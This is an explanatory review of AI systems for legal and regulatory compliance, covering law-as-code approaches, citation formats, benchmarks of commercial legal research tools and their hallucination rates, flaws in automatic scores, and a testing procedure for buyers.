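Several teams have a language model write a rule as code and extract the facts of each case, then run the code to get a decision. Code can reliably keep track of details, such as whether a university has already used a one-time exemption, and carry out a twenty-step calculation without slipping. Researchers were already writing law as code in 1986, when they translated the British Nationality Act by hand into the logic language Prolog, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recounts.

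The Korean rule on unplanned equipment could look like this:

```
total_cost = price + tax + installation
needs_approval = not_in_plan and total_cost >= 30_000_000
```

For an instrument quoted at 28 million won before tax, the program adds the tax and reports that the institution needs approval. It gives the same answer every time. Staff can test it with amounts just above and below the threshold, and an auditor can see which condition produced the result.

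But the program cannot detect errors in its own rule or inputs. If the model that wrote it left out installation, every later answer will use the wrong total. If the model that reads the quotation records 28 million as the price with tax, the program will approve the purchase without an error message. A lawyer has to review the code only once for each version of the rule, but the facts have to be right in every case.

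### How Code-as-Auditor writes and runs a rule

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete recent system of this kind, which encodes each provision in three parts. The applicability condition tests whether the provision governs the case, the compliance condition tests whether the organisation did what the provision requires, and the effect changes the result for other provisions. For example, Article 15(3) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is an exception to the consent requirement in Article 15(1), so its code can change the result for Article 15(1).

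The program reports a violation only if a provision applies and its compliance condition fails. It checks the sub-provisions in the same way, and a single violation anywhere means that the case breaches the law as a whole. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5 reads one provision and writes its code, along with the yes-or-no questions that the code needs answered. It reuses questions from other provisions where it can.
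2. A verifier model scores the result from 0 to 5 on five criteria: whether each new question is necessary, whether it is concrete enough for a yes or no, whether the code follows the hierarchy of the law, whether its logic covers exceptions and missing information, and whether the syntax is valid.
3. The first model revises the code in response. This continues for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the version with the highest score.
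4. When a case arrives, a model splits each question into four, about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. The division comes from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen.
5. A model answers each question with true, false or "not in the record", and the program works out the verdict.

The first three steps happen once for each law, and the last two for every case.

### A breach notice four months late

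One published case concerns Article 34(1) of the Korean act, which requires organisations to notify people of a data breach without delay. The duty began when the police first reported the breach. The organisation received the results of an investigation four months later and sent its notices shortly after that. The notices look prompt only if the delay is counted from the results, and GPT-5 gave the wrong answer when given the case directly.

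Code-as-Auditor checks each element separately. The organisation was the one that had to notify people, and it did notify them. Place makes no difference here. The time check compares the notice with when the duty began, so it returns false. Compliance requires all four checks to return true, so the program reports a violation.

The success came mostly from asking about time as a separate question. The model still had to recognise the police report as the starting point and decide that four months was too long, while the code only combined the answers.

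If the case file had not mentioned the police report, the answer would presumably have been "not in the record", and the system would have reported no violation. Kim and colleagues chose this default because an authority has to prove a breach. It suits a company checking itself less well, because a missing record is often the first sign of a problem. A company can instead use the list of unanswered questions as a list of documents to find. Some of the answers may already be in the file, though, because the model also outputs "not in the record" when it overlooks a sentence.

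### What the scores compare

Kim and colleagues tested the system on existing collections of cases under the EU AI Act and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy commission. They counted a violation as found only if the system named the right article. The first three columns of numbers are F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | EU AI Act | GDPR | Korean decisions | Recall, Korean decisions |
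|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 | 87.5 |
| Describing each flow of information by five features | 77.3 | 57.8 | 31.7 | 27.6 |
| First-order logic | 87.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 60.5 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 80.0 |

On the Korean decisions, Code-as-Auditor found fewer violations than direct prompting but raised far fewer false alarms. Its scores imply a precision of about 42 percent, compared with 18 percent for direct prompting, so more than half of the violations it reported were still false alarms.

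GPT-5 wrote the code and the other structured rules, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged all the cases. The row for direct prompting therefore shows how a weak model performs without help. Kim and colleagues give no score for GPT-5 judging the Korean cases directly, only three examples that it got wrong. In their test on American telemarketing rules, GPT-5 scored 90.7 percent and Code-as-Auditor 92.0, a gap too small to favour code over a strong model.

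The results better support dividing the work between a large model and a small one. With a half-billion-parameter judge, the system scored 86.0 on the AI Act and 42.5 on the Korean decisions, where the next-best method scored about the same with the 7-billion-parameter model. A company could have a large model translate the law once, then run a small model on its own computers so that it never has to send confidential files outside the company.

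Scores levelled off at around ten rounds of verification, and at 14 they fell by 1.5 points on the AI Act, 12.7 on the GDPR and 16.3 on the Korean decisions. Kim and colleagues think the extra rounds made the rules too rigid for real cases. Without the verification loop, the system scored zero because the code contained syntax errors and did not run. A simple instruction to fix the syntax might have prevented that, so the zero is weak evidence that the loop improves the legal content.

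Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop confirms only that the code is a well-formed procedure, not that it matches the meaning of the law. The Korean cases were also easier to read than real files because GPT-5 had condensed each decision into a short description of the central legal points. In an unedited file, the date of the police report might be in an attachment.

### Financial rules with the facts in a table

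Extracting facts is much easier when they are already numbers in a database. Li and colleagues used such data in their work on rules for companies listed on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Experts divided 361 regulations into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition, a constraint and context. They also recorded when one unit refers to another, excludes it or depends on it. From these units they built 307 Python programming tasks, in which the code reads columns such as profit per share.

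One rule concerns bonus shares, which a company gives its shareholders for free. A company may not announce an issue of five or more new shares for every ten existing shares if its earnings per share would then fall below 0.2 yuan. Suppose a company earns 0.28 yuan per share and plans to issue five for every ten. The same profit will be spread over 15 shares instead of ten, so earnings per share fall to 0.28 × 10 ÷ 15 = 0.187 yuan, and the rule forbids the plan.

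Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025, generated faulty code for this rule. One program compared the original earnings per share of 0.28 yuan with the limit and would have allowed the plan. The other always used the smallest share issue that the rule covers. If a company earned 0.36 yuan per share and issued ten new shares for every ten, its earnings per share would fall to 0.18 yuan, but this program would calculate 0.24.

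Testing the code with these two companies would expose both mistakes before anyone used it, and staff could repeat the test after every amendment. Li and colleagues varied the numbers in their tasks to imitate such amendments. However, 70 percent of the tasks require only one or two missing lines, and 19 percent require a whole program. An average score across these tasks would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model can code a rule from scratch.

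### Matching graphs without running code

*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) also divides rules into a subject, a condition, a constraint and a context, but it does not turn them into programs. It builds one graph of the rules and another of the people, events and relations in a case. If a text mentions that CloudX processes data on behalf of RetailCo, the system uses the GDPR's definitions to label CloudX a "processor". It then selects up to ten rule units that might apply, and a trained model scores how well each matches the case, with the highest score determining the answer.

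The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing.

| What the system had to recognise | GraphCompliance | GPT-5 with ordinary search | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British law that implements a given EU directive | 0.802 | 0.744 | 0.778 |
| A sentence in a privacy policy that gives information required by the GDPR | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
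| A contract clause that conflicts with its context | 0.793 | 0.698 | 0.730 |

None of these tasks had the system decide whether an organisation had obeyed a rule. GPT-5 received only one worked example, while GraphCompliance trained on labelled examples of each task. The graphs seem useful for finding the rule that fits a situation. A reviewer can follow a program's verdict condition by condition, which is an advantage over GraphCompliance, whose verdict depends on a learned score.

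### The cost of a wrong tax return

Some mistakes are far more expensive than others. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put a price on each outcome for the 100 tax calculations in SARA, the test that includes Alice and her farm workers:

- If the answer is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the tax owed, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall.
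- A smaller shortfall costs nothing.
- An abstention costs $270, the average cost of filing an American tax return.

The models either answered directly or wrote Prolog. In some runs they wrote both the rules and the facts. In others they received hand-coded rules and five similar cases, and wrote only the facts. The system abstained if a program failed or ran for more than ten seconds.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
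|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, if two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5 solved fewer cases when it wrote its own rules, but the average cost fell by more than half because a failed program costs $270, while a wrong answer can cost thousands. A few large errors dominate these averages, so the margins of error are wide, at $288 either way for GPT-5's direct answers.

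Requiring two runs to agree raised the average cost per case by $13.50, which equals the cost of five more abstentions spread over 100 cases. Removing three wrong answers apparently saved nothing, presumably because they were shortfalls too small to count. A Korean research institution would need a very different formula, because it may have to repay everything it spent in breach of the rules. An office should work out its own costs before deciding how often a system should abstain.

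The low cost with hand-coded rules also excludes the work of coding them. SARA's correct answers come from those same rules, so a system that uses them can never differ from the answer key on the law.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Reasoners or Translators?*, again using the hand-coded rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for tax amounts and for true-or-false claims.

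| Model | Amounts, direct | Amounts, Prolog | Claims, direct | Claims, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |

Prolog made a very large difference to GPT-4o's calculations but little to GPT-5.1's. On true-or-false claims, all four models did better without Prolog, probably because using it required them to describe the facts in exactly the terms that the hand-coded rules expect. GPT-5 judged 92.7 percent of the claims correctly without Prolog. On a version of the same task, Kim and colleagues report only 78.8 percent for GPT-5 and 82.7 percent for Code-as-Auditor, so Code-as-Auditor's lead may depend on how they prompted GPT-5.

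Some of the direct scores may come from memory, because SARA has been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed numbers in both the rules and the cases. On claims about amounts, GPT-5's direct score fell from 98 to 73 percent, while its Prolog score stayed at 95. The drop may exaggerate the role of memory, because the new false claims were only 1 to 5 percent off, too close for a rough calculation to expose. When GPT-5 had to calculate the amount itself, its direct score fell only from 80 to 74 percent.

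### A language made for exceptions

Catala is a programming language designed for statutes. A programmer writes a general rule and attaches exceptions to it, much as a legislature does. Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues explain in *Beyond Checklists* that the program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it decides the case, and if none applies, the program uses the general rule. If two apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict. Many ordinary programs would use whichever exception came first in the code, so nobody would notice that the law was unclear.

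The paper that introduced the Catala language also contains a proof that the core steps of its compiler, which turns Catala code into a form a computer can run, are correct. The proof does not cover the programmer's reading of the statute, which can still be wrong.

Translating law into Catala takes lawyers and programmers hours for each section, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tests whether models can write a first draft. It uses 591 French provisions on matters such as housing benefit and income tax, all with published translations. GPT-4.1 wrote valid syntax for 2 percent of the test provisions without examples and 89 percent with 16. The best smaller models reached 93 percent after training.

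Code can have valid syntax and still apply a rule incorrectly. Besides checking syntax, Lorenzo and colleagues measured how closely the generated code resembled the human version, but they did not run it on any cases. In one example, the human version of a benefit rule applies until the end of September 2023, but the generated code applies until the end of December. If the amount changed on 1 October, the program would pay the old amount for three months. In two other examples, the model invented dates that were not in the text it received. The start and end dates stored with each version of a provision might have prevented these two errors, but a better search would not have.

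Another draft left out an exception introduced by "sauf" ("except"). That draft also had invalid syntax, so it would not have run, whereas the code with the wrong end date probably would have. Lorenzo and colleagues see such code as a way to save time for the people who write the final version, and do not claim that anyone can use it as it stands.

### Checking code against what happened

Most of these tests compare code with another person's translation of the same rule, so they miss any misreading the two share. Bae (2026) instead compared code with what 1,677 listed Korean companies disclosed about themselves, in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. For each year from 2015 to 2023, the code had to determine whether a company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits.

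Bae's hand-written program matched 89.1 percent of 10,901 disclosures. An earlier version, without a transitional rule and a limit on repeated grace periods, matched only 83 to 86 percent in the first three years. The size limits had changed in 2015, but the transitional rule let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That rule is in an addendum to the decree, so a program based only on the main text misclassifies those companies.

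The addendum also contains an ambiguous sentence. It could mean that after March 2018 a company above the new limits received a further three-year grace period, or that it lost its status at once. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the point, but a program has to implement one reading. The two readings give different results for 189 of the disclosures, of which 130 fit the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. Companies can misread the law, so this does not prove the stricter reading right. A compliance office could run both versions and send a lawyer only the cases where the results differ, which here are fewer than 2 percent of the disclosures.

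Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also wrote programs for Bae from different selections of the law. For three of them, Bae's search method seemed to help less when he compared their programs with the disclosures than when he compared them with his own code. Part of that gap is built into the method, but it is still a reason not to grade programs only against the researcher's own reading of the law.

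### When code is worth its cost

Translating rules into code saves money only if the total savings across cases exceed the cost of writing, reviewing and updating the code. In the tax study, hand-coded rules cost $31.65 less per return than the best method without them. If the coding had cost $50,000, it would have paid for itself after about 1,600 returns, as long as the law stayed the same. Exceptions make the work harder because each one can double the number of combinations to check, so ten independent exceptions can produce 1,024 combinations.

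The Korean equipment threshold is a good candidate for translation into code. The rule is numerical, and a university's purchasing system already records the price, tax and date of every order. The same check may also run thousands of times a year. The British reporting pilots had trouble even with numerical rules because banks defined the same terms differently, but a single university can settle its own definitions.

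The question about the German laboratory is a poor candidate for translation into code. It rarely comes up, the facts are in emails, and a person can check a cited answer faster than they can check a new program. Code is also little help in checking a vague duty, such as the foreign partner's duty to "endeavour" to follow the spending rules.

For a single difficult calculation, a model can write a program, run it and discard it. Dou and colleagues found that this helped greatly with calculating baggage fees but not with deciding whether a legal claim followed. When code will decide many cases, a lawyer should control the interpretation. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes a similar earlier project, in which GPT-4o drafted and revised the Prolog rules and a human engineer decided what the law meant.

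## Tracing claims to provisions and testing the system

When an answer is in prose instead of code, a reviewer has to rely on its citations to check it. The citations are much more useful if they show which provision supports each claim.

### A list at the end or a provision for every claim

In most RAG systems, the model writes its answer first and lists its sources on the last line. For the question about the German partner's budget, the model might explain the approval, the amended agreement and the exchange-rate exception in one paragraph and end with "Articles 28 and 73". The reader then has to work out which article each claim comes from. If the model has added a deadline from memory, the reader can't tell from the list that neither article contains one.

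RefWalk reverses the order. The model has to copy a provision's identifier from the retrieved text, list the claims it takes from that provision, and only then write its answer. For the same question, the result looks roughly like this:

- **Cost-Use Standards, Article 28.** Paragraph 5: the institution needs prior approval and must amend the agreement before it budgets the money. Exception: amounts that change only through exchange rates.
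- **Cost-Use Standards, Article 73.** Paragraph 1, item 8: a change to joint-research money needs prior approval, with the same exception.
- **Answer.** The team needs approval for the extra tests.

The first two entries have no place for a deadline recalled from memory, but one could still appear in the final answer, which is ordinary prose. The format also doesn't guarantee that a provision supports the claims listed under it. Software can confirm that the provision's identifier exists, but someone still has to read the provision to check the claims.

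Ju and Lee tested both formats on the Korean research questions with RefWalk's search and two models from 2026. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Format | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | List at the end | 57.0 | 56.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Claims under provisions | 68.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | List at the end | 40.0 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
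| Qwen3.5-4B | Claims under provisions | 57.1 | 46.5 | 47.0 |

The format made both models cite more selectively, and the smaller model improved more. It also raised the citation precision of PIKE-RAG, which uses a different search, from 56.2 to 64.3. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, RefWalk reached 65.7 and ordinary RAG 52.6, but those two systems also differ in how they search. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gap between them was 15.7 points, and the format accounts for 11 of those points.

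Even those 11 points may not come from the format alone. RefWalk's prompt also includes the question's topic and conditions and an instruction to look for exceptions, while the simpler prompt has neither. Citation F1 on the HIPAA rules rose from 73.3 to 85.3, but there RefWalk's prompt includes an instruction to cite one rule by default. Most of the HIPAA questions need only one passage, so that instruction alone would improve the score.

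The precision score counts a citation as wrong if the article is outside the governing set, even if the article exists and supports the claim. For example, the published set for a question much like the university's leaves out Article 74, so an answer that correctly cited it for the approval procedure would lose points. A precision of 68 therefore does not mean that the model invented 32 percent of its citations. The model chooses from ten retrieved articles, so most of the wrong citations are probably real provisions that matter less to the question, although Ju and Lee write of hallucinated citations.

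The score also does not detect the opposite error, a false claim listed under a correct article. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should examine how each important claim relates to its authority, including whether the authority applies to the place and date in question and whether the answer omits another authority it needs.

### Citing the exact paragraph

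Under all of these scores, a citation is correct if it points to the right article. When Ju and Lee required the exact paragraph or item, citation F1 fell from 54.9 to 38.1 for RefWalk and from 46.7 to 29.0 for ordinary RAG.

Part of the drop may come from the answer key. About 69 percent of its references name only an article, so an answer that cites Article 28(5) where the key has Article 28 may be marked wrong for being more precise. A narrower score compares only references to paragraphs and items, using the 154 questions whose key includes such references. RefWalk scored 42.7 on this measure, and the other systems scored between 12.2 and 29.7.

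When a system cites a long article with similar provisions, it should quote the words it relies on. Article 73, for example, has twelve items, including similar rules for joint and commissioned research, so the right one is harder to find than in a short article. If the system quotes the rule, software can check that the quotation appears in the stored text, and the reader can see at once which type of research it concerns.

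### False citations and missing ones

Ju and Lee designed the format to favour precision because they consider a false citation far more dangerous than a missing one. Qwen3.6-35B gained 11 points of precision and lost only 2.7 points of recall.

Their view makes sense for documents that go to a court or a supervisor. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing authorities that do not exist or do not support their argument.

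Compliance breaches, though, are often omissions. In *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention a fine of C$7.5 million that Canada's financial intelligence agency imposed on the Royal Bank of Canada for failing to report suspicious transactions. Suppose a bank clerk asks what to do about an odd transfer, and the answer correctly describes the identity checks but leaves out the duty to report. The answer could have 100 percent citation precision, but a clerk who followed it would commit the same kind of breach.

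A missing provision is also harder to notice than a false citation. A reader who opens a false citation can see that the article is about something else, but has nothing to check when a provision is left out. Precision should therefore not take priority in general, though it deserves more weight when someone will file the answer. Recall deserves more weight when someone will act on the answer.

### Commercial research tools since 2024

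In 2024, legal publishers were advertising AI research tools with "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) describes the first preregistered test of such tools, a Stanford study in which the researchers fixed their method in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

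Later tests used different questions and products, so their results do not show a trend. The most favourable is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which tested ChatGPT and three specialised products on 200 questions about American law in July 2025. The four products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent. Half of each score was for accuracy, 40 percent for the quality of the sources and 10 percent for presentation. The lawyers lost some points because their answers were shorter than the model answers. Suppliers could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer, so the four products may not be typical.

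Results were much worse when Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, but they made opposite kinds of error. Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the laws in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the laws, but 69 percent of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out most of the explanation they gave the other systems.

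STARA, a research system that some of the same team had helped to build, scored 83 percent. Government lawyers had compiled the answer key over more than six months, but STARA named 181 laws that were not in it, and these counted as errors. The researchers checked all 181 and found that 135 were correct, which raised STARA's score to 92 percent. They could check these laws because STARA cited a statute for each one, but it gave them no citations for the 69 laws it missed.

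The corrected score cannot be compared with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers did not correct those in the same way. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 also turned out to be correct.

### How answer length changes the error rate

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted errors by claim and by answer. They paired each of two search methods, BM25 and the embedding model E5, with each of four language models released between 2023 and 2025. The eight resulting systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of their answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The table shows the GDPR results for four of the systems.

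| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 and GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 and Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5 and Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

Mixtral's claims were wrong three times as often as GPT-5's, but the first three systems look almost equally reliable by answer because GPT-5 wrote much longer answers. If each claim has a 1.5 percent chance of being unsupported, an answer with 18 claims has about a 24 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, close to the observed figure. A supplier can therefore make the same product look good by quoting the error rate per claim, or lower the error rate per answer by shortening the answers and leaving out conditions.

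Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 questions written by a legal expert and concluded that the main patterns held, but the system that did best on the original questions did not do best on the expert's. On the civil code, the share of answers with an unsupported claim rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent for BM25 with GPT-5 and fell from 9.5 to 8.5 percent for E5 with GPT-4.

Many of the expert's questions contained a false premise. In an example from the original set, the user asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Many systems answered as if the premise were true. On the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR, 31 percent of the answers from BM25 with GPT-5 contained an unsupported claim.

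The automatic checking is uncertain. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the study reports that 16.6 percent of answers contained contradicted claims, but only 8.3 percent contained claims that were either contradicted or unsupported. The second group includes the first, so its percentage should not be smaller. The two figures probably come from different checking programs that disagreed about the same answers.

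*Commit or Abstain?* found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented more than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1, so these percentages are not current error rates.

### A score that barely changes without the rules

Human graders are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic scores. Gokhan and colleagues created one called RePASs, together with the Abu Dhabi questions in ObliQA. It compares an answer with the retrieved passages and needs no model answer. Small language models estimate three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

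- **Entailment (E)** measures support. For each sentence of the answer, the program finds the passage sentence most likely to imply it, and E is the average of these probabilities.
- **Contradiction (C)** is calculated in the same way from the passage sentence most likely to contradict each sentence of the answer.
- **Obligation coverage (O)** is the share of the duties in the passages that some sentence of the answer implies with a probability above 0.7.

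The formula combines them:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) ÷ 3

Deußer and colleagues tested the score by asking models the same questions with and without the retrieved passages. In both cases they scored the answers against the passages, even when the model had not seen them. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, were:

| Qwen2.5-7B | E | C | O | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
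| Without any passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |

With passages, the formula gives (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.669, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Without passages, it gives (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.657. The two scores are almost the same, but the answers written without passages cited nothing, misstated duties and left out binding conditions. Another small model, Teuken-7B, had the same gap of 0.011.

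Without the passages, obligation coverage fell by 0.132, as it should, but contradiction also fell by 0.108, which offset most of the loss in the score. A vague answer makes few specific claims, so it contains few contradictions. General remarks about compliance also tend to resemble some sentence in a rulebook, which keeps entailment high. An answer with zero entailment, zero contradiction and zero coverage would still score 0.333, because the formula adds 1 before dividing by 3.

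This weakness was visible almost two years earlier in RIRAG-2025, a competition on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. In *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) describe a program they entered, which used part of RePASs to pick out the duties in the retrieved passages and pasted them together as an answer. It scored 0.947, while answers by human experts had scored 0.859. The team's best readable answers scored only 0.639, even though the system that wrote them had used RePASs to choose among drafts and revise the best one.

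The experts' answers also had a contradiction score of 0.260, about three times that of Qwen's answers without passages. The experts and Qwen answered different questions, but a contradiction measure on which experts do so much worse than a model guessing at the rules is hard to trust. When Gokhan and colleagues validated RePASs, they showed that expert answers score well, but a useful score must also be low for bad answers.

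Ju and Lee avoid much of this problem by comparing each claim with a reference answer, but someone has to write those answers. Deußer and colleagues recommend always reporting results without retrieval alongside the main score. That control takes very little extra work, since it uses the same questions and model.

### Test questions from the training documents

A score can also be misleading when a model has trained on material from the test. ObliQA's published training and test questions come from overlapping sets of documents. For example, the same passage might answer a training question about when a firm must report a shortage of cash and a test question about whom it must report to. A search model may find the passage for the test question because it learned to favour that passage during training. It would not have that advantage with a rulebook it had not been trained on.

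This is why Deußer and colleagues kept each rulebook in a single group, with 32 of the 40 for training, six for validation and two for a final test. All 40 stayed searchable, as they would be in an office. The researchers did not run the same model on both the old and new divisions, so it is unknown how much the old one inflated scores. Scores from the old division are not comparable with theirs.

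Buyers face other versions of the same problem. A language model's training data may include a public test and its answers. A supplier that receives a buyer's sample questions may adjust its product to answer those questions well. Vals AI did not give suppliers its questions before the test.

### The same request twenty times

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, measured how much the content of compliance documents varies. One task was a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The assessment must describe the planned use, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards.

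Five models wrote the assessment for the same scenario 20 times with each of four prompts. The consistency score measures how regularly each field, such as the storage period, appears across the runs. It is 1 if every field appears in every run.

| Model | Prompt with the text of the law | Prompt with a list of 21 required items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.77 |
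| Ministral 8B | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The checklist greatly improved the three least consistent models. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the law's general wording, which leaves the model to decide what an assessment should contain. Bücheler and colleagues also used a fairly high randomness setting (a temperature of 0.7), and a lower one would probably reduce the variation.

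Qwen2.5-7B was the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral 8B included more of the required fields. The field for compliance mechanisms appeared less than half the time, averaged over the models and prompts. The study checked only whether a field was present, so an assessment with a poor entry under "risks" would still count as complete.

A second task shows that such a score can mean little. The models produced 400 digital battery passports, which EU law will require. Nearly all contained the required information, but only 13 passed every technical check.

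How staff use a product can affect its answers as much as chance does. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI the same 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all the states and once in a mode that covers up to three states at a time. Twelve answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 percent in the survey to 83 percent in the narrower mode.

Many published results come from a single run. Ju and Lee fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. This helps others repeat the experiment but doesn't show how much the scores would change with another seed. A difference of one or two points between two systems on their 231 questions may therefore be due to chance.

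### A test for buyers and reviewers

An office considering a product can avoid most of these problems by running its own test. A few hundred questions are enough to start.

1. **Collect real questions.** The office takes them from its own emails and help-desk records and keeps the original wording, since people rarely use the vocabulary of the rules. It can show the supplier a few examples but should hold back the rest. It should add some questions that the documents cannot settle and some with a false premise. "How soon must we notify the agency of a minor change to our German partner's budget?" wrongly assumes that the change is minor and needs no approval.

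2. **Have experts establish the governing sets.** Two people who know the rules list the necessary provisions independently, and a third resolves their differences. They should mark which provisions are essential and which are only helpful. After the test, they also need to check the provisions that a system cited and they had not listed, as the Stanford team did with STARA. If the office compares several products, it has to do this for all of them, or the one that it checks will gain an unfair advantage.

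3. **Grade the answers blind.** Two people assess each answer without knowing which product wrote it. For every claim, they check whether the cited provision exists, was in force on the relevant date and supports the claim. They then note what the answer leaves out. Vals AI used at least two graders per answer and sent every score of zero to a third.

4. **Report scores by number of documents.** An average over mostly easy questions can hide failure on the hard ones. If one question in eight crosses from one document to another, as on the Korean agency's official list, an office needs about 240 questions to get 30 of that kind. It may be better to search the records for more of them and report them separately. Even with 30, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

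5. **Run the controls.** The same model should answer the questions once without any documents and once with exactly the right provisions. If the result without documents is nearly as good, either the model already knows the rules or the score does not measure what the office needs. The citations will usually show which. The second run separates search errors from reasoning errors. An office that uses an automatic score should also give it some expert answers and some passages simply pasted together, and reject the score if the pasted text wins.

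6. **Repeat every question.** Three runs are a reasonable minimum, in the mode that staff will use. The office should record how often the product is right on average and how often it is right every time. A product that is wrong on the same tenth of the questions has the same average as one that is wrong a tenth of the time on every question. Repetition will expose many errors of the second product, but the first will give the same wrong answer each time.

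7. **Put a price on each kind of error.** Suppose two products each answer 100 questions about budget changes. Product A overlooks 2 necessary approvals and demands 20 that nobody needs. Product B overlooks 5 and demands 5. Each overlooked approval leads to a repayment of 22.5 million won, the value of the extra €15,000 for the German laboratory, and each needless application takes up staff time worth 300,000 won. If the agency discovers every breach, product A costs 2 × 22.5 + 20 × 0.3 = 51 million won and product B costs 5 × 22.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 114 million. Product A makes more than twice as many errors but is the better choice, unless an overlooked approval costs less than 1.5 million won.

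## Using these systems in firms and supervisory agencies

After an office has tested and bought a system, it still has to decide which answers staff may act on without asking a colleague. Other organisations have published little that would help it decide.

### Documented uses and announcements

The most detailed accounts come from single organisations. Ontario Power Generation logged its agent's searches, a Big Four firm compared its system's verdicts with those of its analysts, and the trial of ComplianceNLP recorded the gaps the system missed. The BIS has published a method for screening prospectuses, but its tests are not evidence that any supervisor uses it routinely.

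The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework in November 2026 for examining banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) disclosed in a footnote that AI helped prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. This shows that the OCC has used AI to help draft a document, but it isn't evidence that the agency uses AI to examine banks.

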